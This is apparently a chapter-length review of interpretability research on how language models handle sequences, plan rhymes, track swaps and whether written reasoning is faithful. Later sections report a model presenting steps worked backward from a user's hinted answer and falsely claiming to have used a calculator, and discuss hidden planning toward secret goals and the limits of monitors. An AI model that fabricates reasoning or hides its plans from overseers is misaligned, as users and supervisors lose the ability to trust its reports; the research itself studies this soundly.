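Models also learn sequences of days, months and numbers in training, but seem to store many of these differently from an anthem. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and 4 into 5. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. To count as a successor head, a head had to favour the correct next item over all others in its sequence for more than half of the items tested.

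The output looks like chaining, because the current item is the cue for the next. But if the model stored a separate link for each pair, the link from Monday to Tuesday would have nothing in common with the link from 1 to 2. Gould and colleagues found that the items share a code for their place. They split the representation of item i in sequence s into two parts:

$[i_s] = v_i + v_s$

Here $v_i$ stands for the item's place in its sequence and $v_s$ for the sequence. Combining the place from one item with the sequence from another gave the right item for every held-out pair. The split also worked for Roman numerals, which were not used to find it, except for I, V and X, which are also letters of the alphabet. For example, the place from "III" and the sequence from "Monday" gave "Wednesday".

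In the model they studied most closely, part of this code repeats every ten items. The tokens "2", "32", "February" and "twelve" share one feature, and "5", "35" and "fifth" share another. When the researchers replaced the feature for 5 in "fifth" with the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth", the successor of "seventh".

This fits a positional code better than a chain of separate links. The head reads the item's place, moves one place on and finds the item there. The evidence is strongest for numbers. Swapping a feature for one that marks a later place worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 but only 53% for months, and it did not work for days or letters. The researchers could read a place from the word "Monday", but the head may not use that place to get to "Tuesday", so the model could still store the days as links.

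A positional code does not make backward recall easy either. The heads favour later items over earlier ones, and the swaps mostly failed when the new position came before the old one. A model may need other components to go from Tuesday to Monday, even if it represents the positions of both days.

Some models may use a different mechanism. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about 1 billion active parameters, which continued such sequences correctly 76 to 81% of the time. In two of them, the leading candidates for successor heads attended mostly to the latest item, as expected. In the third, Pythia 1B, the top candidate put 91% of its attention on the item before the latest one. But the study chose candidates by where they attend, so it may have missed a head in Pythia that does the same job.

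### Asking both ways

An evaluator cannot conclude from one wrong answer that a model lacks a fact. Suppose a developer tries to remove Ann Lee's private address, 12 Mill Road, from a model. The model might no longer give the address when asked where she lives, but still give her name when asked who lives at 12 Mill Road. Berglund and colleagues cite an editing method that changed facts in only one direction. If a model stores a separate entry for each direction, deleting one could leave the other intact.

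A test of whether a model knows something should therefore ask for the fact in both directions and include multiple-choice questions, since a model may recognise an answer it can't produce. With four options, a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, so the evaluator needs enough questions to tell knowledge from luck, and should vary where the right answer appears. The evaluator could also let the model reason in writing and give it the opening of a passage that contained the fact.

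A correct answer in one direction is poor evidence that a model can use the fact in the other, and rewording the question does not test the reverse direction. Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of their questions across all 13 models and found no significant difference.

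## Planning a rhyme before writing the line

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end on a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose the rhyme first and pick the earlier words to suit it. To choose the rhyme first, it would have to represent the word in its activations before writing it. The earlier experiments could not test this because the lists, facts and novels they used all existed before the model began its answer.

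### A starving rabbit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to break Haiku's activations into features, each of which mostly stands for one idea. At the line break after "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active.

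When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also made it end the line in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by adding a feature for that word. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "green" or "rabbit" at the line break produced a line ending in that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break.

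When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words before the rhyme also changed, and the line lost its comparison. The "rabbit" features had promoted other features that are active before phrases such as "like a".

They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their second network may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment because Haiku is a closed model, so most later work uses open models.

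### Two tests on one couplet

Maar and colleagues divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, a model represents something about a later word before writing it. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. One of their couplets shows how to detect each part. The first line describes a sturdy house and ends in "brick", and the second is "And stood for years, enduring every trick".

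To test for forward planning, a researcher changes the activation at the end of the first line to resemble the activation after lines ending in "pain" or "rain". If the second line then ends in "-ain", the activation at that point controls a rhyme several words later. With this change, Gemma 2 9B tended to finish the line with "sun and rain".

The new ending also replaced "every" with "sun and", but a change in the earlier words is not enough to show backward planning. Those words must also make the rhyme more likely. To test this, the researcher deletes the first line and the last word, then has the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every" many times. The words pass the test if the model writes "trick" or another "-ick" word more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes.

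*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives an example of forward planning without backward planning. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the model has not worked back from "Austin" to choose it.

In terms of probability, backward planning means weighting each possible next word $w$ by how likely it makes the goal $g$:

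$P(w\,|\,c, g) \propto P(w\,|\,c)\,P(g\,|\,c, w)$

Here $c$ is the text so far. Suppose the text is "Someone who handles financial records is" and the goal is "accountant". With invented numbers, the model might by default give "a" a probability of 0.8 and "an" 0.2. If "accountant" has a probability of 0.5 after "an" and 0.001 after "a", the products are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for "an" and 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 for "a", so "an" gets 99% of the total. A model with no goal would write "a" and then need a different noun.

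### Twenty-three models under steering

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They used ten groups of rhyming words and 105 first lines for each group. To steer from "-ick" to "-ain", they averaged the activations at the end of the first line over 85 lines of each kind and added the difference, slightly enlarged:

$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{ain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ick}})$

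With this vector added at a single token, each model wrote 50 second lines for each of 20 new first lines. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. Only the models that were worst at rhyming fell well short of their normal rate.

With the first line deleted, the second line still led to the intended rhyme more often than chance in every model, where chance is how often the other rhymes came up. Lines the models wrote under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

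In the larger Gemma 2 model, two attention heads accounted for most of the effect of steering. In the brick couplet, the model's score for "sun" minus its score for "every" was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. Changing only the output of these two heads raised the difference to 4.61. This was 89% of the increase from full steering. In three other couplets, the share was between 59% and 93%. The researchers chose places where steering made a large difference, so these words are not typical. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but their output usually mattered only towards the end of the second line.

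Steering also worked on questions. Switching the planned noun at the question mark from one like "eye" to one like "heart" made a model write "an" less often and "a" more often. The article comes before the noun, so this is backward planning by one word, and it appeared in all 23 models.

### Qwen and the rhyme it fetches late

Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from one family, Qwen3, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On sentences like the one about the accountant, only the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a". The models in between had features for words like "accountant", and multiplying the strength of those features by five made the models write "an" much more often. Models write "a" by default, so removing the features hurt performance only when the right article was "an".

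Hanna and Ameisen traced the features behind the rhyme word in couplets and found a different process. The model writes most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line activate and cause the model to attend to the end of the first line. The model retrieves the rhyme sound from there and picks a word that fits.

The researchers then suppressed the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those of another couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for couplets without steering. This meets their definition of forward planning because they intervened a whole line before the rhyme.

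Their test for backward planning was stricter than that of Maar and colleagues. They took two versions of the second line, one the model had written normally and one it had written while steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed them. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme while writing the steered line, it should have reached that rhyme more often from there than from the original line, but it did no better. Without steering at this last step, the model still ended the steered lines with the original rhyme almost 60% of the time.

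Features representing a short-range plan appeared in only a small minority of couplets. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen added such features while a model was continuing a children's story, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream".

### Readable at the line break, seldom used there

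*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares probes with patching in 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters to test whether models use the rhyme information that a probe can read. Ma and Rui used probes to predict the rhyme word from the activation at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each of the three families, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the second line.

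Ma and Rui then took two couplets with different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced activations from the first with those from the second. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at one token.

| Model | At the last word of the first line | At the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
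| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information it had stored at the line break. In its early layers, the last word of the first line controls the rhyme, and around layer 30 control shifts to the line break. Five attention heads account for most of this shift. Ma and Rui changed the rhyme 57% of the time by intervening only on the path from the last word through those heads, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole activation at the best single layer. They tested only five pairs of words, so the percentages could be quite inaccurate, but the difference between the models is too large to be explained by the choice of words.

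Maar and colleagues had already found the same exception using steering, and a second in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Nobody has shown why these models are exceptions. Size alone doesn't explain it, because Llama has more than twice as many parameters as the larger Gemma.

### Early in the network, late in the line

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as a plan only if it pointed to a specific later word and if suppressing it changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the later word. No feature met these conditions, and the features for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote it, when cues from the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had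 to" combined.

The same model did meet the criteria on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When it was about to write a comma, a feature pointing to that "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. This suggests planning, but closing the bracket would remove the "1" whatever the feature represented. In another task, the supposed planning feature for a "2" in a formula was in the first layer, at the word "find" early in the prompt. The description of the formula would normally come after "find", in which case the activations at that word could not contain any information about it.

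*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that small models commit to a rhyme in the early layers of the network and never correct it. In one test, Gemma 2 2B had to supply the last word of a four-line verse whose third line ended in "about". Suppressing features for "-out" and adding one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from almost nothing to 46%, but only at the final token of the prompt, just before the model would write the rhyme. A later correction to the paper adds that the line break has no effect in either of the two models tested. The finding is about how a model picks the next word, so it is not evidence that the model plans the line.

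### Why the studies disagree

Each study set a different standard for backward planning.

| Study | Evidence required | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | The second line, without its last word, leads to the rhyme more often than chance | Yes, in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A steered line leads to the new rhyme better than the original line does | No clear effect, with a slight trend in the larger models |
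| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature for one later word changes the words before it and removes that word | No, in Gemma 2 2B |
| Ma and Rui | None; they measured only the rhyme | Not tested |

Maar and colleagues' test is easy to pass. A model can pass by picking "rain" two words from the end and writing "sun and" to lead up to it, without planning the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen's test is hard to pass, partly for reasons unrelated to planning. Their steering failed more often than it worked, and including the failures dilutes the comparison, since those lines wouldn't be expected to lead up to the new rhyme. They also picked out rhyme features by a rule that misses many of them, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the layer and token where steering worked best. Nainani and colleagues looked for single words, so a model that had settled on a sound without choosing a word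 would fail their test.

The studies' findings about the mechanism agree more than their conclusions do. In both the Gemma model with the two heads and the largest Qwen model, the rhyme is available from the end of the first line, and the model uses it mainly near the end of the second. Open models of this size probably plan the last few words of a line much more often than the whole line.

Haiku seems to plan further ahead. In a couplet about moonlight, it first wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". After the researchers injected "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which differs from the original line starting at the first word.

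### A goal or a reminder

The open models could produce all their steering results without planning. Changing the activation at "brick" may only change the model's record of the word it has just read. If the model retrieves "-ain" from that position near the end of the line, it will write "rain" without having planned the word earlier. This explanation fits the Qwen and Llama models well, because the last word of the first line controls their rhymes throughout.

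That explanation does not fit a case in which the rhyme sound stays the same and only the intended word changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, reports such a case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the researchers estimated a direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that word now or later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the direction for "fight" was active at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended on "light". Both words rhyme with "night", so a changed memory of the first line can't explain the new wording.

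Another doubt is that "light" may bring up "morning" because the two are related in meaning, just as "green" may bring up a meadow. The model would then represent the later word in advance, and that word would affect the line, but the model would not be choosing its words in order to reach it. The articles are the better test because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun's first sound, and "an" has no connection in meaning with "accountant".

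Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, as a side effect of their direction. When they strengthened those features while holding all the others fixed, most of the effect disappeared. The "accountant" features therefore act largely through other features, including ones that promote the article. Sentences such as "Now there is 1", where the verb must agree with a number that comes after it, gave similar results. This is the clearest evidence for backward planning, though the planned word is only one word ahead.

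The original objection was that a model may represent a likely later word without using it. That is true of what probes found at the line break in Qwen and Llama, but not of Haiku, where suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the rhyme and the words before it. Suppressing a feature is stronger evidence that the model uses it than injecting one, because an injected feature could have an influence that the model's own activations never have.

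### What a goal does to the two accounts

A strict chain can't hold a goal, because its only cue after "His hunger was" is "was", which can't favour "like a" when the goal is "rabbit" and "a powerful" when it is "habit". A compound cue can also include "grab it" from the first line and use it to find a rhyme at the end. This is enough to explain the late rhymes of the Qwen models, but not the behaviour of Haiku, where a word that had not yet appeared in the text affected the line.

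A goal isn't a positional code either. "Rabbit" is the seventh word of its line and "habit" is the sixth word of the alternative line, so the model had tied the rhyme at most to the end of the line, not to a numbered place. Position still matters for finding the rhyme, because near the end of one line the Qwen models look back to the end of another for the sound.

A planned rhyme is closer to the plan that Lashley thought skilled action requires, though it specifies much less. It fixes one word and leaves open how the model reaches it. Links between neighbouring words could supply much of the rest of the line.

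### Reading a plan before the text shows it

Someone reading the carrot couplet as Haiku writes it sees "rabbit" only at the end, but could have learned the word from the activations at the line break, seven words earlier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activation from that description. For Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

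To test whether the description reflected something the model used, they edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Because the edit also changed the food, it may have altered the subject of the poem as well as the planned word.

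The same description contained things that were not in the prompt, including a request to fix a poem and a line about painting in a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at several neighbouring tokens. A supervisor who saw an alarming plan in one description should check whether the plan also appears in the descriptions at neighbouring tokens, and then test it by steering or another method.

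A reading can also miss information that a model is using. The researchers who exchanged "fight" for "light" applied the same method while Claude was breaking lines at a fixed width, which requires counting characters. Numbers appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked Claude for the count. The method finds only content that the model is ready to put into words and that a single token can express, so an empty readout is weak evidence that there is no plan.

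Outside poetry, this method has detected the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. That is closer to what a supervisor would want to catch, but the researchers had created the bad behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. In ordinary text, where later words aren't fixed in advance, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone. A couplet is unusually easy to monitor because the supervisor knows where the rhyming word will come and has a short list of what it might be.

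Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model with strong hidden planning could work towards a secret goal without writing any of it down. They saw little complex planning in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but planning increased with model size, and forward planning developed before backward planning. A monitor that looks only for representations of a later word could therefore raise many false alarms in smaller models, which often represent the word but make little use of it until they are about to write it.

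## Tracking a series of swaps

A model that chooses a rhyme early determines the end of a line before its middle. A model can also compute the result of a series of steps without working through them in order. The clearest evidence comes from a task in which several objects swap places and the model has to output their final positions.

Suppose A, B and C stand in a row and a model reads four instructions.

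| Step | Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap places 1 and 2 | B A C |
| 2 | Swap places 2 and 3 | B C A |
| 3 | Swap places 1 and 2 | C B A |
| 4 | Swap places 2 and 3 | C A B |

The order of the instructions matters. The first two give B C A, but in the opposite order they would give C A B. A person would probably keep track of the current row and update it after each step. This resembles chaining, because each row is the starting point for the next.

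Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Each token stood for one rearrangement, which could move any number of the objects. After each token, the model had to give the objects' current order. It never received its own answers as input, so it had to work out each order inside the network.

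### Four ways to reach the last row

The sequential algorithm does what the person does. If $a_t$ is the rearrangement at step t and $s_t$ the resulting order, then

$s_t = s_{t-1}\,a_t$

Each token needs the result from the token before it, and a layer can use only the outputs of earlier layers. Each further step therefore requires another layer, so 100 rearrangements would require 99 layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this limit but notes an exception for tasks in which several updates can be merged into one simpler update.

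Rearrangements can merge in this way, and the associative algorithm takes advantage of it. It relies on the fact that the grouping of the steps makes no difference, as long as their order stays the same:

$((a_1 a_2)\,a_3)\,a_4 = (a_1 a_2)(a_3 a_4)$

In the example, steps 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end of the row, and so do steps 3 and 4. Doing this twice turns A B C into B C A and then C A B, the right answer. The next table shows which steps each token has combined.

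| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| After layer 1 | Step 1 | Steps 1–2 | Steps 2–3 | Steps 3–4 |
| After layer 2 | Step 1 | Steps 1–2 | Steps 1–3 | Steps 1–4 |

The row after step 3, C B A, appears at token 3 only because the model has to output it there. The model computes the answer at token 4 in the same layer by combining steps 1–2 with steps 3–4, without using C B A. A model that had to output only the final row would never need to compute C B A. Since each layer doubles the number of steps a token covers, seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements.

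With three objects, a parallel algorithm can also track the order in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. Each of the six possible rearrangements is a rotation of the row, with or without one fixed swap, and a swap reverses the direction of the rotations after it. A model could count the swaps before each token, use the count to mark each rotation as forwards or backwards, and add up the rotations. This method doesn't work with five objects, and the number of layers almost certainly has to grow with the length of the sequence.

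In the parity-associative algorithm, the model first computes whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which takes a fixed number of layers. After an even number of swaps, A B C can only end up as A B C, B C A or C A B. The model then determines which of the three is correct by combining steps in pairs, much as in the associative algorithm.

### Telling them apart

Li and colleagues used two tests to identify the algorithm. In prefix patching, they took two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement and so ended in different orders. They ran the model on one, but at a chosen layer they replaced the activations of all tokens up to a certain point with those from the other sequence. If the final answer switched, the information about the first rearrangement was still in those tokens. If it didn't, the information had already moved to later ones. In the second test, they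 used a probe to check whether the current order could be read from each token's activation.

| Algorithm | Layers for 100 steps | How far the first step's influence has spread | Orders a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 99 | One token further with each layer | One more with each layer |
| Parallel (three objects) | A fixed few | To the end at a fixed layer | All from a fixed layer on |
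| Associative | 7 | Twice as far with each layer | Twice as many with each layer |
| Parity-associative | About 7 | Parity reaches the end early, while the rest doubles | Parity everywhere early, while full orders double |

For example, after six layers a probe should be able to read 64 of the 100 orders in an associative model but only about seven in a sequential one.

The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. In the parity group, attention heads in the early layers attended mainly to rearrangements made of an odd number of swaps. With three objects, a probe at about the second layer of such a model gave the right order a probability of one third, as expected if the model had narrowed the six possible orders to three.

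Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm, but their design had largely ruled it out. Most of their tests used Pythia-160M, whose 12 layers cannot take 99 steps one at a time. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative, because the models could have used it with three objects. Li and colleagues also warn that a model could match an algorithm's signature and still work somewhat differently. For instance, the attention in the associative models looked like several overlapping trees with some redundant branches.

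### Longer sequences and the choice of method

Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length of those they were trained on, but accuracy dropped steeply on longer ones. If every layer doubled the number of steps covered, 12 layers would be enough for 4,096 rearrangements, so a lack of layers can't explain the drop.

The associative models generally handled extra length better than the parity-associative ones. As sequences got longer, the parity-associative models kept getting the parity of the answer right for longer than the answer itself, so their weak point is choosing among the remaining orders. In a separate experiment, five GPT-2 models learned sequences of up to 25 rearrangements perfectly. The two that had learned the associative algorithm could also solve sequences of 50, but the three parity-associative ones could not.

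Which of the two methods a model learned depended more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had first trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they had not. Sometimes changing only the order of the training examples changed the result. The researchers could also steer a model towards either method by choosing what it learned first. Learning to report parity led to the parity-associative algorithm, while learning to predict sequences with certain statistical patterns led to the associative one.

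These tendencies may not carry over even to a reworded version of the task. In a later version of their paper, Li and colleagues give the instructions in English, such as "Swap positions 2 and 3." The Pythia model already trained on ordinary text looked parity-associative, and the one without that training looked associative, the reverse of the usual pattern. Both again seemed to combine steps in pairs. The paper reports only one model of each kind.

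Theory suggests that such shortcuts exist for many other tasks. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can track any system with a fixed set of states over inputs whose length grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open the question of when training will find a shortcut.

### One step per layer

In a smaller, informal test, the experimenter trained eight-layer transformers to combine up to six rearrangements of three objects. The models had more layers than steps, so the sequential algorithm would fit. Ordinary training, in which the model learns to predict every token, still never produced it. The correct answer appeared by the third layer, with no sign of the intermediate orders.

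The experimenter concluded that the model had memorised a table of all $6^6 = 46{,}656$ combinations. But three layers are also exactly what the associative algorithm needs for six rearrangements, and searching for intermediate orders would not easily distinguish that algorithm from a memorised table.

Getting a standard transformer to take the steps in order required several conditions:

- The order of the steps had to matter. In an earlier task with plus and minus signs, the model simply counted the minus signs.
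- At first, training rewarded only the final answer. Once the model always got this right, it went on to ordinary training and kept its method.
- Longer sequences counted for more, with six-step examples weighted 36 times as heavily as one-step examples.

Even then, success depended on the random starting weights. Transformers that reused the same weights in every layer learned the sequential algorithm more easily.

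In the successful model, the intermediate orders appeared one after another at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, so some layers seem to have taken two steps. Erasing the activations at the layer where the model needed an intermediate order mostly ruined the answer, but erasing them at later layers did no harm. This is good evidence that the model passed its results along in order. The experiment was very small, but it suggests that a shortage of layers was not the only reason the sequential algorithm was missing from the larger study.

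### Writing each state down

A transformer can avoid the limit on layers by writing each intermediate result into the text, where it becomes an input for the next step. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) examined small transformers that had learned to do this. The models had two layers with one attention head each. They read up to 32 inputs followed by an end marker, then wrote the state reached after each input.

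Their tasks did not include swaps, but the mechanism would work for the example with A, B and C. The four instructions are tokens 1 to 4, the marker is token 5, and the model has written B A C as token 6 and B C A as token 7. It would find the next row as follows:

1. The head in the first layer attends to the marker and retrieves its position, 5.
2. The model subtracts this from its current position and adds one: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
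3. The head in the second layer attends to token 3 and retrieves the third instruction, "swap places 1 and 2".
4. The rest of the second layer applies this instruction to B C A, the row the model has just written, and the model writes C B A.

Cabannes and colleagues call this circuit an iteration head. It combines the two accounts of serial order, because the latest state leads to the next one, as in a chain, while a position determines which instruction to use. It also has to subtract one position from another, which may be why counting from the end of a list is so hard for larger models. The models with shorter vectors had trouble with the subtraction and sometimes learned other methods.

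When Cabannes and colleagues blocked attention either to the marker or to the matching input, accuracy fell almost to chance, which confirmed that the models relied on the circuit. The part that finds the input works separately from the part that updates the state. After a model had learned to copy sequences of 0s and 1s, retraining only the final part of its second layer taught it to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even.

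However, a model that writes down every state doesn't necessarily use those states. Transformers with a single layer also learned to write the correct series of odd and even states, although an iteration head needs two layers. They could have counted the 1s from scratch at each step. The written states would then be correct and in order, but the model wouldn't have used any of them to compute the next.

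In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that written states can matter in the swap task itself. They trained small transformers on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The models handled sequences a hundred times longer than their number of layers by writing out every state. Patching showed that each new state depended mainly on the last written state and the next rearrangement. The models also succeeded on tests that mixed rearrangements never seen together in training, which would be difficult for a model that relied on patterns in the whole input.

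A model that writes no steps may compute in a tree, combining some later steps before it has the result of the earlier ones. If it writes the steps out, it can use each one as the input to the next. The text alone does not show whether the model did this, and whether large models do it in their written reasoning is a separate question.

### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of these experiments trained small models on one narrow task, so they show what a transformer can learn, which may differ from what a large model does with an ordinary request. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies models of up to 70 billion parameters without training them for the task. Each text describes seven boxes and a series of changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with a question about what one box contains.

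The models did not seem to update the boxes' contents as they read. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a probe at the last token detected whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, but another probe, trained to locate each mentioned object, stayed below 30%. The box's earlier contents also did not become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, as they would have under the sequential algorithm. The model apparently gathered the relevant changes all at once after reading the question.

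This method can cause errors that a step-by-step update would not. When an instruction removes an object, the model marks the object as removed without properly tying the mark to a box. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. But the 13-billion-parameter model left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so in 49%. When a text removed an object and later put it back, the smaller model wrongly left it out 62% of the time and the larger model only 1%, so the larger model must take the order into account in some way.

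Tang and colleagues therefore agree with the study of rearrangements that models don't take the steps one by one, but they did not find the tree of combined steps that study found. They suspect the difference comes from the task. Each change to a box names the object, so a model can often collect the objects mentioned with that box. This would not help with an instruction like "Swap places 1 and 2", which names no object.

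Large models can also fail to track swaps, even with many layers. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, described three people changing places in a line and asked models whether one was now to the left or right of another. Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, answered correctly 82% of the time after one swap but only 54% after two, about the same as guessing. When told to write out its reasoning, it scored between 72% and 90% after two to ten swaps. GPT-4o was almost perfect with or without that instruction. Both models date from 2024, and the scores measure only their accuracy, not how they reached their answers.

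The number of layers still limits how much a model can do without writing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read, such as written reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related measure has grown only slowly in open models, roughly in line with their number of layers, but that designs letting a model reason without writing could raise it a great deal.

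Such a limit applies only to steps that have to wait for one another, and a task may contain many more steps than that. For example, a model that repeatedly combines rearrangements in pairs can combine a hundred of them in seven sequential steps. Someone supervising a model therefore can't assume that it must have written out its work just because the task has more steps than the model has layers.

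## Written reasoning as evidence of how an answer was reached

When a model writes out its work, the text looks like a chain, because each step seems to lead to the next and the last one to the answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if the stated steps are the ones that produced the answer. Models often do better on hard problems when they reason in writing first, as the larger Qwen models did when counting from the end of a list. But a better score does not show that the chain of thought is faithful.

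### The condition for a chain

Suppose a model reads a question q, writes the steps $s_1$ to $s_n$ and gives an answer a. The text is a chain if

$s_k = f(s_{k-1}, q), \qquad a = g(s_n)$

Each step depends on the one before it, and the answer depends on the last step. The question can supply new material along the way, such as the next instruction in a series of swaps, but not the result. "Depends" here means that if someone changes step k − 1 and nothing else, step k should change to match. Many arguments branch, so that step 5 might rest on steps 2 and 4. In those arguments, each step must depend on the steps that the text gives as its reasons.

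*CASE* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the question may influence the answer only through the written steps. Nothing in an ordinary transformer's design enforces this, because the question stays in the context and the model can attend to it at any step. Hiding the question just before the answer would not be enough, since the activations at the written steps already contain information from the question.

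A reader can see how the written steps should depend on each other, but not whether they actually do. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes between the dependence a reader infers from the meaning of the steps and the dependence that appears in the model's behaviour. The two can differ even in simple arithmetic.

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24 − 8 and adds, "I got 400." The model writes "17 × 24 = 408", then "408 − 8 = 400". It may have multiplied and then subtracted, or it may have accepted 400, added 8 and presented 408 as the product. The text is the same and correct either way, so telling the two apart requires changing the prompt or the text.

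| What someone changes | Model that calculates | Model that works back from the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the hint is 400) | 408, then 400 | 408, then 400 |
| The hint becomes 390 | 408, then 400 | 398, then 390 |
| The written 408 becomes 418 | 410 | 400, or 410 if it still does the subtraction |

The last row shows a weakness in the condition as stated. A model that worked back from the hint may still subtract 8 from whatever number is on the page, so its answer does depend on the last step, even though the first step came from the answer. A test therefore has to check where a step came from as well as what follows from it.

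### A cosine that fits the hint

The Anthropic researchers who studied the carrot couplet found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards in this way. They asked it to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and included in the prompt that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot directly compute this cosine. It wrote 0.8, which gives exactly 4 when multiplied by 5. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 would seem plausible to most readers.

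The researchers traced the 0.8 to features for the 4 in the hint and the 5 in the upcoming multiplication, which together activated a feature for 4 divided by 5. Suppressing these features moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's steps changed and led to the new answer.

The same model could also follow the steps it wrote. In a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, it worked out the square root of 64 and reached the right answer regardless of the hint, though it sometimes second-guessed itself along the way. When it was asked for the cosine of 23423 without a hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign that it had calculated its answer, although their method misses part of what the network computes.

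A reader could notice that the claim about the calculator is false, but the 0.8 gives no such clue. A comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's announcement of the work, compares the calculation worked backward from its answer to a planned rhyme, because in both cases the model settles on the end first and then finds a way to reach it.

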